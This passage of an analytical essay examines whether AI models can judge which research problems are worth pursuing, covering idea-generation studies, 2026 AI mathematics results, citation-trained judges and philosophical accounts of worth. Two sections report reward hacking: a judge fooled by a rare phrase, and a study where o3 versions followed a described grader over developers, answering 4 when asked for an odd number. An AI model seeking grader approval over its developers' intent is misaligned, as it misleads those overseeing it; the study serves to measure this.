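But it is easier to write a novel idea than one that also works. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed. Average overall ratings fell by roughly two points for the model's ideas and by about 0.6 for the human ones, which ended up slightly ahead. With only 43 projects, that lead could easily be due to chance, but the ratings of the model's ideas clearly fell more.

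This agrees with Zhong and colleagues' blind review, in which reviewers found the proposals well written but doubted they would work. It also suggests that novelty scores measure problem framing poorly. A researcher may not have pursued an idea because she never thought of it or because she has a good sense of why it would fail, and in both cases the idea looks new to a reviewer who sees only the proposal.

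### How many ideas make up for weak framing?

In the first study by Si and colleagues, a model wrote 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, and a separate step ranked them. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, because the model kept repeating itself. Still, good ranking of many ideas might replace good framing, and the bell-curve model of ranking lets us estimate how many ideas that would take.

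Suppose that a research group's ideas are on average one standard deviation better than a model's, and equally varied. Both sides use the same ranker, whose predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with the ideas' true value. The top-ranked of the group's ten ideas is then worth $1 + 1.54\rho$ on average, measured from the model's average idea. The top-ranked of $n$ ideas from the model is worth $\rho\, m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a bell curve. To catch up, the model needs

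$$m_n = 1.54 + \frac{1}{\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.7, as it was for Claude Opus 5.5's predictions about small programs, $m_n$ must be about 2.97, which requires about 400 distinct ideas. If only one idea in 20 is distinct, the model has to write 8,000, and probably more, since repeats become more common as it writes more ideas. If $\rho$ is 0.31, which corresponds to Fable 5's agreement with safety researchers, $m_n$ must be about 4.8, which requires more than half a million distinct ideas.

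So generating many ideas can make up for mediocre framing if the ranking is good, but it becomes hopeless quite quickly if the ranking isn't. The calculation also assumes that the model's ideas vary in every direction. If none of them involves questioning last year's result, ranking them won't turn up candidate seven.

### The same few methods

Models seem to lack variety even when someone else supplies the question. In *Thinking Like a Scientist?*, Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) extracted the research question from each of 1,000 recent computer science papers, asked three models how they would study it, and compared the suggestions with the approaches used in the papers.

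Carlon and colleagues compared the AI systems that papers and models proposed to use. They measured variety as an effective number, meaning the number of equally popular systems that would give the same spread. It was 1,232 for the papers and between 59 and 96 for the models. The three models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, mostly agreed with one another more than with the papers. The correlation between two models' rankings of the options was 0.55 to 0.68, compared with 0.33 to 0.56 between a model and the papers. Consulting several models may therefore add less than it seems to.

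Some of the narrowing is probably unavoidable. Much of it came from models not naming academic systems that appeared only once in the papers, and authors often build a system for their own study, which nobody else could have named. Carlon and colleagues also tested only the models' first suggestions and didn't judge whether these were worse than the systems in the papers, and a familiar system can be the sensible choice. Their results do show that the models responded to the question rather than giving everyone the same answer.

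Zhong and colleagues cite a similar comparison, from July 2026, that sorted ideas by the kind of gap they fill and how they fill it. The models' ideas clustered around connecting and combining existing lines of work, while human papers covered more kinds of contribution. But the models had received a short list of related papers and a request for a new idea, so combining those papers was a natural response. Human researchers may have started instead from a failed experiment or an argument with a colleague.

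### Who posed the problems that AI solved?

None of these studies used the models that produced the major mathematical results of 2026, some of which surprised experts. Those models can clearly do original work, but in most recorded cases they worked on problems that people had already stated.

In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems that experts had set as a challenge (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The first historically significant proof by an AI model, according to Quanta Magazine, answered one of the thousands of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In August, OpenAI set its Astra model on ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) wanted to see the prompts and the number of failed attempts on other problems, which OpenAI hadn't released.

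The largest collection came in October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems.

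The model needed very little help once it had a problem. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement who compiled the list of problems. It might even have used a model to search the literature for suitable ones. Choosing from questions mathematicians had already asked would take good appraisal, but it wouldn't involve posing new ones.

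We can't tell whether a model poses good problems by counting the ones it has solved. A question becomes a famous open problem only after people have stated it, failed to answer it and decided that they care about it, so a list of open problems would not include any deep questions the model had invented itself.

### New questions inside old ones

Solving a given problem can still involve framing, because the solver has to decide which smaller problems to work on. One of the October results settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The original problem is to determine whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that none can. The same question about fractions stayed open because, as Leech and colleagues explain, nobody could define the whole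 numbers within the fractions by a suitable formula. The model's proof does not need such a definition.

This is a small version of what the art students did. The researchers told them to draw a still life but let them choose what to put in it. Similarly, the model had to answer Hilbert's question but could choose its approach. Its choice is also easier to judge than an art student's, because a proof either reaches the goal or doesn't. A model can try many ways of restating a problem and keep one that works. Candidate seven has no such goal, since the group never set out to answer the question it raises.

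The special cases are harder to classify. When a model can't prove a conjecture, either the model or a person has to decide which weaker statement is still worth proving. The October release includes a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic later proved in full. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who described it as an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. If the model picked that target itself, it showed some taste. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs, so for most of the others outsiders can't tell whether the model or a person picked the weaker version.

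Conjectures come a little closer to posing a problem. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and several physicists on the scattering of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula that nobody had written down, and an internal model proved it. But the physicists had already picked the quantity and worked out its first cases by hand. GPT-5.2 had to find the pattern, which is a good deal more than solving an exercise but less than deciding that gluon scattering was worth studying again.

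A comparable case in biology is the design of binders, small proteins that attach to a target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic gave its models a long prompt and a large pool of processors and let them work on their own. Claude chose where on each target to bind. That choice can determine whether a binder works, but somebody had already decided to make binders.

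### An enzyme system and a prediction about "Bel"

A better possible example of a model finding its own problem comes from genetics. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Such a search can turn up many odd patterns that nobody asked about, so the agents would have had to decide which ones deserved attention. That decision is similar to the second look at the logs that produced candidate seven.

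People disagree about how much of that judgement was Claude's. In Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

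Anthropic's reply addresses copying but not Mestre's suggestion about guidance. If the team asked the agents to look for anything unusual, it left most of the framing to them, but it had already done much of the framing if it asked for enzymes of a certain kind in a certain part of the genome. The full instructions and a record of what the team said to the agents along the way would settle most of this. It's also possible that two groups reading the same public databases noticed the same thing. If so, Claude would have passed the test that Zhong and colleagues set, by independently arriving at something that human researchers had chosen to pursue.

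For mathematics, the strongest claim so far is a prediction of what OpenAI will announce about the model behind the October results, which Leech and colleagues call "Bel". On 23 October, the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an essay about how OpenAI would try to show that Bel had research taste. According to the essay, the company would say that Bel could start from one problem in a mathematician's area and then "autonomously find and exhaust all related problems in their research program". The essay doesn't describe a demonstration, and OpenAI doesn't make this claim in its statement on the October release.

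Such a demonstration would be impressive, but a person would still have chosen the problem. Mathematicians often extend a programme by asking whether a theorem also holds in higher dimensions or under weaker assumptions, and a model that has learned from many papers should be good at asking this. Starting a programme is harder to learn from papers, because there are far fewer examples and most failed attempts left no record. A convincing test would be to publish models' questions and then count how many mathematicians take them up. Zhong and colleagues have set up a similar public leaderboard, which scores proposals against papers that researchers publish later.

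The mathematician Mark Braverman thinks people would still have to make the main decision, about what matters, even if a model asked excellent questions. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that when theorems were hard to prove, mathematicians could judge what mattered more or less automatically, by whether a result advanced an established goal or got past a famous obstacle. Now that proofs are easy to produce, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions deserve attention. AI can help them explore, he writes, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

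Braverman's claim is about authority, so it allows for models that ask interesting questions. A model could pose a question that mathematicians spend decades on, as Erdős did, but the mathematicians would still have decided that it was worth the time. The claim implies that a model can't establish the worth of its questions by itself, and that any test of problem framing has to rely on somebody's view of which problems were worth choosing.

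## Whether what people reward is what is worth doing

A model that correctly predicts which of two papers will get more citations has learned something about what researchers approve of. Whether it has also learned what is worth doing depends on what makes something worth doing. There are at least three accounts of this, and prediction can teach a model more about worth under some than under others.

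### The key in the barrel

On the first account, an experiment is worth doing if it is useful for some further aim. If the research group wants to avoid building five years of work on an error, then candidate seven, the check on last year's result, is worth doing if it is likely enough to reveal such an error. Such judgements can be tested against results, so a model trained on enough results could learn to make them, as models have begun to do for changes to small programs. But somebody has to supply the aim. Anyone who asks why the group should care about errors needs either a further aim or a different account.

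On the second account, worth is whatever qualified judges agree on. David Hume defended a view like this about art in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He observed that people's tastes differ enormously, yet nobody takes seriously a critic who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. Hume concluded that few people are good judges, since a good judge needs sound sense, fine perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The joint verdict of such people, he wrote, is "the true standard of taste and beauty".

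Tong and colleagues cite Hume when they justify training a model on citations, which they treat as the scientific community's verdict. This stretches Hume's view quite a lot. A citation count includes people who cite their friends, and people who never read the paper. Hume also trusted admiration that had lasted, like Homer's two thousand years of readers, and he thought that verdicts in science changed more than verdicts on poetry. Aristotle and Descartes had each lost their following, while Virgil kept his. (Hume's "science" included philosophy and theology.)

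Even so, on Hume's account a predictive model could learn a good deal of this judgement. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* points out that Hume gives a second standard, the general rules of art. He describes these rules as observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages, and predictive models are good at finding such regularities. To learn the joint verdict, a model would also have to work out whose approval counts. Hume considers this a question of fact, so a record that named the reviewers and showed how their earlier judgements turned out might help answer it.

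Even good judges would still disagree about some things. Hume says a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. Similarly, if a cautious researcher and a bold one are both good judges, there may be no correct ranking of their favourite experiments for a model to learn.

On the third account, worth does not depend on anyone's verdict. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large barrel. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other detects a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as discerning if nobody had ever emptied the barrel.

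Hume doesn't think a poem has beauty independently of how people respond to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he holds that the values critics deal with are essentially pleasures of the imagination. On the third account, the worth of research doesn't depend on people's responses, so a question could be worth answering even if every good judge found it dull. A model that predicted approval perfectly would then learn about worth only to the extent that approval matches it, and the record of approval can't show how closely the two match.

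The third account is hard to test because when people say that an earlier generation overlooked something valuable, their evidence usually includes a later generation's approval. Defenders of the account can answer that this limits what we can find out about worth but doesn't affect whether it exists.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

Approval is a poor guide to quality on any of these accounts if people mostly approve of what others already like. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured this effect with a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The software divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants in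 their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads in every world, so the researchers could compare how popular the same song became in each one.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice and report that each time about 700 people entered each world and about 1,400 chose independently. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw them listed with the most downloaded at the top.

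The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the independent listeners, which is still a kind of popularity, but without social influence. In all eight worlds of both experiments, downloads were more unequal than among the independent listeners. A song's share also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when songs were listed by popularity. Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

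The experimenters showed people an inverted ranking of the songs' popularity in a follow-up study with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, though this didn't hold for the market as a whole.

Citations may spread in a similar way, because researchers find papers through other papers' references. In an extreme version, two papers are equally good, and each new citation goes to one of them with probability proportional to one plus the citations it already has. After $n$ citations, the probability that the first paper has exactly $k$ of them is

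$$P(k) = \frac{1}{n+1} \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \ldots, n$$

so every split is equally likely. With 100 citations, one paper ends up with at least twice as many as the other 67 per cent of the time. If a coin toss decided each citation, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The winning papers in the main test by Tong and colleagues had at least twice as many citations as the losers, but a gap of that size doesn't by itself show that the winner was better.

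Current models predict real citations from titles and abstracts too well for citations to be this arbitrary. Luck that affects papers separately also does limited harm, because a model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs averages much of it out. Luck does more harm when it affects a whole topic. If an early accident makes a topic popular, later papers on it all benefit, and the model learns to prefer the topic. Salganik and colleagues could detect such accidents by comparing eight worlds, but there is only one history of science. Tong and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing papers within the same field and, in one test, papers on similar topics.

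Training on citations also made the judge better at predicting other kinds of approval. It picked the paper with the higher peer-review scores 88.5 per cent of the time, up from 76.8 before training, and the paper with more online attention 86.3 per cent of the time, up from 78.1. The model has therefore learned to recognise something that several audiences reward. Quality would explain this, but so would fashion, since reviewers, authors and online readers often get excited about the same things.

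### Papers that waited a century

Time might correct these mistakes, as Hume expected it to, but it can take very long. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied the citations of 22 million papers to find "sleeping beauties", which attract little notice for years and then become popular. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, $t_m$, and add up how far the paper falls below that line:

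$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ and $\ell_t$ is the height of the line. A paper whose citations rise steadily to 20 a year over ten years has a $B$ of 0. A paper with no citations until the tenth year, when it gets 20, has a $B$ of 90.

The highest value was 11,600, for a 1906 paper on adsorption whose citations began rising sharply in 2002. Citations also began rising sharply that year for Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many measurements with a few. The 1955 paper that proposed an index of scientific citations was rarely cited for almost fifty years. Ke and colleagues found that delays varied continuously, with no clear boundary between papers like these and ordinary ones.

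For about 80 per cent of the top thousand sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. A model that perfectly predicted what an author's own field would approve of could have missed most of these papers.

But not all of them were mistakes. The second most extreme case is a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, whose citations rose sharply in 2007. Physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, only a few years earlier, and graphite oxide is a convenient material for making something similar. On the first account of worth, chemists in 1958 weren't wrong to ignore a use that didn't exist yet. A low citation count doesn't always mean neglect either. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics was famous among physicists long before its citations rose sharply in 1994.

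Chance must also play some part. *A mathematical theory of citing* shows that simulated scientists who cite at random can produce a sleeping beauty. But a simple simulation by Ke and colleagues, in which well-cited papers attract more citations, produced nothing like the extreme cases. They could count only the papers that were eventually rediscovered, because valuable papers that never were would look just like bad ones.

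Different communities also recognise papers at different times. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated $B$ twice for about 850,000 papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The correlation between the two values was only 0.09. So developers have to decide whose recognition a model should predict, and how long after publication.

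Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future time. But they have to train on the citations papers have received so far, which for their test papers from 2025 means a couple of years' worth at most. They acknowledge that some high-potential papers get few citations at first.

### One fashionable phrase in a thousand ideas

Errors like these do more damage when developers use a model's predictions as a reward for training another system. Training then pushes that system toward whatever scores highest, including ideas unlike any in the scoring model's training data.

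Suppose that the true worth of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A scoring model is exactly right about 999 ideas in every 1,000. The remaining idea contains a fashionable phrase that adds 10 points to its score, whatever the idea is worth. This model picks the better of two random ideas 99.9 per cent of the time, far better than any real one. But here is what happens when someone uses it to pick the best idea from a larger number:

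| Ideas to choose from | Average worth of the top-scoring idea | Average worth of the best idea |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Suppose the scoring greatly overrates any idea that contains a certain rare phrase. The phrase will hardly ever appear among 10 ideas but usually will among 1,000, and an idea that contains it will win however bad it is. Reinforcement learning can make this worse than a simple search would, because it makes whatever scored well more common, including the phrase. If the quality of ideas and the scoring errors both followed bell curves, looking through more ideas would keep helping. The danger comes from rare, large errors, which a test on ordinary pairs of ideas hardly detects.

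Tong and colleagues trained a model in this way and called it Scientific Thinker. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a follow-up, also as a title and abstract. For each paper it writes several ideas, and a small version of the citation-trained judge compares every pair. The reward for idea $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

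where $G$ is the number of ideas and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge prefers idea $i$ to idea $j$ and 0 if it doesn't.

After training on 4,000 papers, Scientific Thinker wrote ideas for 200 others. Three general models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on whether each idea had more potential impact than one from the same model before training. The larger version won 81.5 per cent of these votes, and 83.0 per cent on papers from later in the year.

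The team also repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations. The resulting model won 73.0 per cent of the votes on the first set of papers and 70.5 per cent on the later ones, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. So about three quarters of the original gain on the first set, and over 60 per cent on the second, appeared without any citation training. Citations seem to have added something, but much of what Scientific Thinker learned may be how to write abstracts that language models rate highly.

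Using models as evaluators makes this harder to rule out, because the three voting models probably share some of the judge's preferences. In another comparison, Scientific Thinker's ideas won 54.2 per cent of the time against ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but those models also did the voting. Tong and colleagues point out that nobody has carried out any of the ideas. In a study by Si and colleagues, researchers carried out an earlier model's ideas, and the ratings fell sharply. So the Scientific Thinker experiment shows that a model can learn to produce ideas that other models choose, but it provides little evidence that those ideas are more worth pursuing on any of the three accounts.

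### Asked for an odd number, it answered 4

A model trained for approval may also learn to aim for the approval itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one example, the prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained apparently stray text describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

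Usually it is much harder to tell what a model is aiming at. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. The team therefore separated the two. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, these described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, and developers who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. Both copies then wrote programs, and the team calculated

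$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, developers against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, developers for})$$

where each rate is how often a copy used list comprehensions. If the first copy used them 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the developers would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. When they set other authorities against each other, such as users against developers, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little. They also tested honesty in two situations, one where the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise and one where it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports. The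 late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose habits the researchers knew. The gap on list comprehensions was 86 points for a model that another team had deliberately trained to exploit graders, and 33 points for the unmodified model.

This evidence comes from one training run and concerns coding style and honesty. Nobody has reported the same test on Scientific Thinker, but that model also learned by reinforcement, with a judge that people can describe to it. If it has learned to propose whatever the judge prefers, it will appear to have good taste wherever the judge is right. A group deciding whether to check last year's result would then get good advice only if the judge happened to favour checks.

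### More citations and fewer topics

Scoring papers one at a time also ignores how the value of each depends on the others. Suppose two research groups want to solve the same problem. Method A has a 60 per cent chance of working, method B has an independent 40 per cent chance, and a method that works will work for both groups. If both groups choose A, the chance of a solution is 60 per cent. If each group tries a different method, the chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76 per cent. A judge that scored each proposal separately would recommend A to both groups.

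Some evidence suggests that research with AI already has this problem. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to find the 310,957 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

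To measure the range of topics, the team turned each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took batches of papers and calculated

$$\text{extent} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

where $p_i$ is a paper's position and $c$ is the centre of the batch. For papers that used AI, the median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller. This measure depends on the single most distant paper in each batch, but a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread over topics, also showed more concentration. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were crowding around a few results without building much on each other's work.

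Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity and funding had almost nothing to do with how much researchers used AI to study it. The availability of data seemed to matter much more, though they say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the papers they studied date from before large language models, and the AI in them mostly analysed data and didn't choose problems. AI papers got almost twice as many citations a year as others, so a model trained to judge papers by citations could learn to favour AI papers, and with them the topics where data is plentiful.

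Other studies are more encouraging. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers that use AI tend to be more novel and have more impact, though this depends on how researchers use it. The overall range of research could still be narrower, because the papers can all be unusual in much the same way. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on other proteins. This fits the explanation about data quite well, since AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none and researchers moved towards it.

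### Committees count citations too

Defenders of these models can reply that the people who judge research already rely on the same proxies. Ke and colleagues note that universities and funders increasingly use citations to decide on jobs, promotions and grants, and Gong and colleagues mention the lists of approved journals that tenure committees use. Expert opinion isn't an obviously better standard. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which agreement between reviewers averaged 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

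A model's proxy is also easier to examine and replace. Tong and colleagues published the rule that decides which paper in a pair counts as better, so anyone can object to it. Gong and colleagues objected partly because citations depend on journal prestige and authors' connections. They call their own measure, journal tiers, a proxy, not true quality. Another team could use citations after twenty years, or only those from other fields. It would be much harder to change what a hundred committee members look for, and many of them couldn't say what that is.

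This is a good reply to anyone who trusts committees but distrusts models for using citations. It doesn't show that either committees or models measure worth, and it applies less well to what a model has learned than to what its developers trained it on. Anyone can read the rule for labelling pairs, but Højmark and colleagues needed a special experiment to find out whether a model was following its grader. Choosing a new proxy also requires some reason to think it is closer to worth than the old one, and the old data can't provide that reason.

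Replacing many inconsistent judges with one consistent model can also make an unusual proposal less likely to find a funder. Suppose such a proposal has a 10 per cent chance of appealing to any given funder. If ten funders decide independently, the chance that at least one of them likes it is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent. If all ten follow the same model, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Funders could keep some variety in their decisions by using models trained on different proxies, as long as those models don't all give low scores to the same proposals.

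## Judging against the evidence of the past

Some good ideas looked bad on the evidence available when people first pursued them. A model that learns from past work might reject such ideas for the same reasons most experts did. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, two management researchers, based an argument on this concern in 2024. Results from autumn 2026 tested part of it, when AI models overturned several beliefs that most computer scientists held.

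### Fifty-pound birds

Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), argue roughly as follows.

B1. A predictive model's output reflects what its past data make likely.

B2. New knowledge and new ventures often begin with a belief that the existing data don't support.

B3. People can hold such beliefs, and they run experiments that create the missing data.

B4. Therefore predictive models can't replace people in deciding which new things to try.

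Felin and Holweg support B1 with a thought experiment about a language model from 1633, trained on everything people had written by then. Most of those texts put the earth at the centre, so they expect the model, if asked about Galileo's view that the earth goes round the sun, to call him deluded. They add that it couldn't tell his view from the astrology of Tycho Brahe, another eminent astronomer, because it can only assess a claim by how often people make it.

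The example for B2 is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in it. The German gliding pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. Nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903, Samuel Langley's machine failed before a large audience, and the *New York Times* guessed that success would take one to ten million years. Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

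The Wright brothers' belief that human flight was possible led them to divide it into three problems (lift, propulsion and steering) and test wing shapes in their own wind tunnel. Felin and Holweg call the gap between what people believe and what the data support a "data-belief asymmetry", and they think new knowledge depends on it. A system whose only objective is to reduce its prediction errors gets no reward for seeking out surprises.

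Felin and Holweg direct this argument partly at Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who treat prediction as central to decisions under uncertainty. But those economists also said that a decision needs judgement about payoffs, so the two views are closer than Felin and Holweg suggest.

### A straight-A student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, reached a similar view by thinking about his own education. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he recalls that he could predict the test questions at school. As a doctoral student, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher whose only ideas that weren't already in a book were useless variations. He suspects that being good at school was part of the problem.

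Wolf thinks developers are training models to be very good students. Hard benchmarks reward them for answering questions somebody can already answer, whereas Copernicus put the sun at the centre "despite all his training dataset". Wolf would prefer to take a recent discovery the model can't know about and test whether the model starts asking the right questions. He also wrote that language models hadn't yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but they have since done so.

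### What the Wright brothers read

The 1633 example does not separate predicting what astronomers say from predicting what planets do. Knowing the majority view helps a model predict what astronomers say, but when the model predicts a table of planetary positions, the better theory gives the lower loss however few people believe it. Kepler used his 1627 tables, which put the sun at the centre, to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the sun in November 1631. The French astronomer Pierre Gassendi observed Mercury within a fraction of a degree of the predicted position, while older tables were wrong by several degrees. So the record of 1633 already contained good evidence for a theory that most texts rejected.

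A model from 1633 might still have failed to use that evidence when somebody asked about Galileo. It could perhaps have predicted Mercury's position correctly while answering that Galileo was deluded. Vafa and colleagues trained a model that predicted the motion of planets very accurately without learning the law behind it, and language models often repeat a popular error unless the prompt suggests a careful author.

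The Wrights also relied on past data much more than B2 suggests. Felin and Holweg report that they asked the Smithsonian Institution for records of earlier attempts and went through Lilienthal's measurements, some of which turned out to overstate lift. Engineers of the time calculated lift with the formula

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C$$

where $L$ is the lift in pounds, $S$ is the wing's area in square feet, $V$ is the speed in miles per hour, $C$ depends on the wing's shape and angle, and $k$ is a constant. The usual value of $k$ was 0.005, which dated from the eighteenth century. The Wrights' 1901 glider had about 290 square feet of wing. At 20 miles an hour, with $C$ at 0.5, the formula gives 290 pounds of lift, enough for the glider and a pilot. But the glider performed much worse than the brothers had calculated, and they came to put $k$ at about 0.0033. That gives only 191 pounds, which isn't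 enough.

Most engineering texts available to train a model in 1900 would have put Smeaton's coefficient, used to calculate lift, at 0.005. The model might also have learned that this figure was in doubt, because Langley had published a lower one in 1891. But someone still had to measure air pressure to settle the question.

B2 therefore needs rewording. The Wrights chose different data rather than ignoring the data. LeConte considered how much birds weigh, while the brothers watched how birds held their wings in a turn. Lilienthal's death was evidence that gliding was dangerous, but he had made about 2,000 glides before it. Felin and Holweg partly acknowledge this when they quote Michael Polanyi's remark that "things are not labeled evidence in nature". The Wrights were good at deciding which evidence mattered to the question, which is closer to problem framing than to faith.

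### Wings that nobody has built

Felin and Holweg also say that a language model can't go beyond what its inputs cover. This is true in a sense, but a learner's inputs can cover more than the cases it has seen. Suppose that a 100-square-foot wing lifts 20 pounds at 10 miles an hour and 80 pounds at 20, and that a 200-square-foot wing lifts 40 pounds at 10. Nobody has tried the larger wing at 20. A learner that multiplies the effects of area and speed predicts that it will lift 160 pounds, twice the most anyone has observed, while a learner that adds them predicts 100. Both learn only from the past, but only one is right, so the outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias.

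A model can be part of a system that carries out the test flight, even though prediction alone doesn't. Rosco Hunter makes this point in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024), arguing that an experiment is a sequence of actions, so a model that can predict the next sensible action can run one. He agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model with no way to act on its surroundings can't produce new knowledge about them. Models have since run many experiments, and in Jaffe and Sherburn's test the best model chose a series of experiments more efficiently than an expert did.

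Hunter also disputes the claim that models can't hold contrarian beliefs. He asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it said no. He then told it to answer as a creative scientist who develops theories of unexpected phenomena, and it suggested that consciousness might arise from the quantum states of the table's particles.

The example shows that a model can depart from the consensus on request. But Felin and Holweg measure a belief by how willing somebody is to act on it, and by that standard a few sentences about tables hardly count as one. The example also shows how easy contrarian ideas are to produce.

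### One contrarian in two hundred

Most beliefs that go against the evidence are wrong. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose flight as an example because it turned out well, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether an idea is a delusion or ahead of its time. This is the weakest part of their argument, because deciding which unlikely ideas to back is the judgement in question.

Suppose that one contrarian idea in 200 is right, and that a research group can afford to test ten. If the group picks at random, it should expect to find 0.05 good ideas, or one for every 20 groups that try. Now suppose that some sign, such as a worked-out account of why earlier attempts failed, accompanies 60 per cent of the right ideas and 3 per cent of the wrong ones. Among ideas with the sign, the share that are right is

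$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.6}{0.005 \times 0.6 + 0.995 \times 0.03} = 0.09$$

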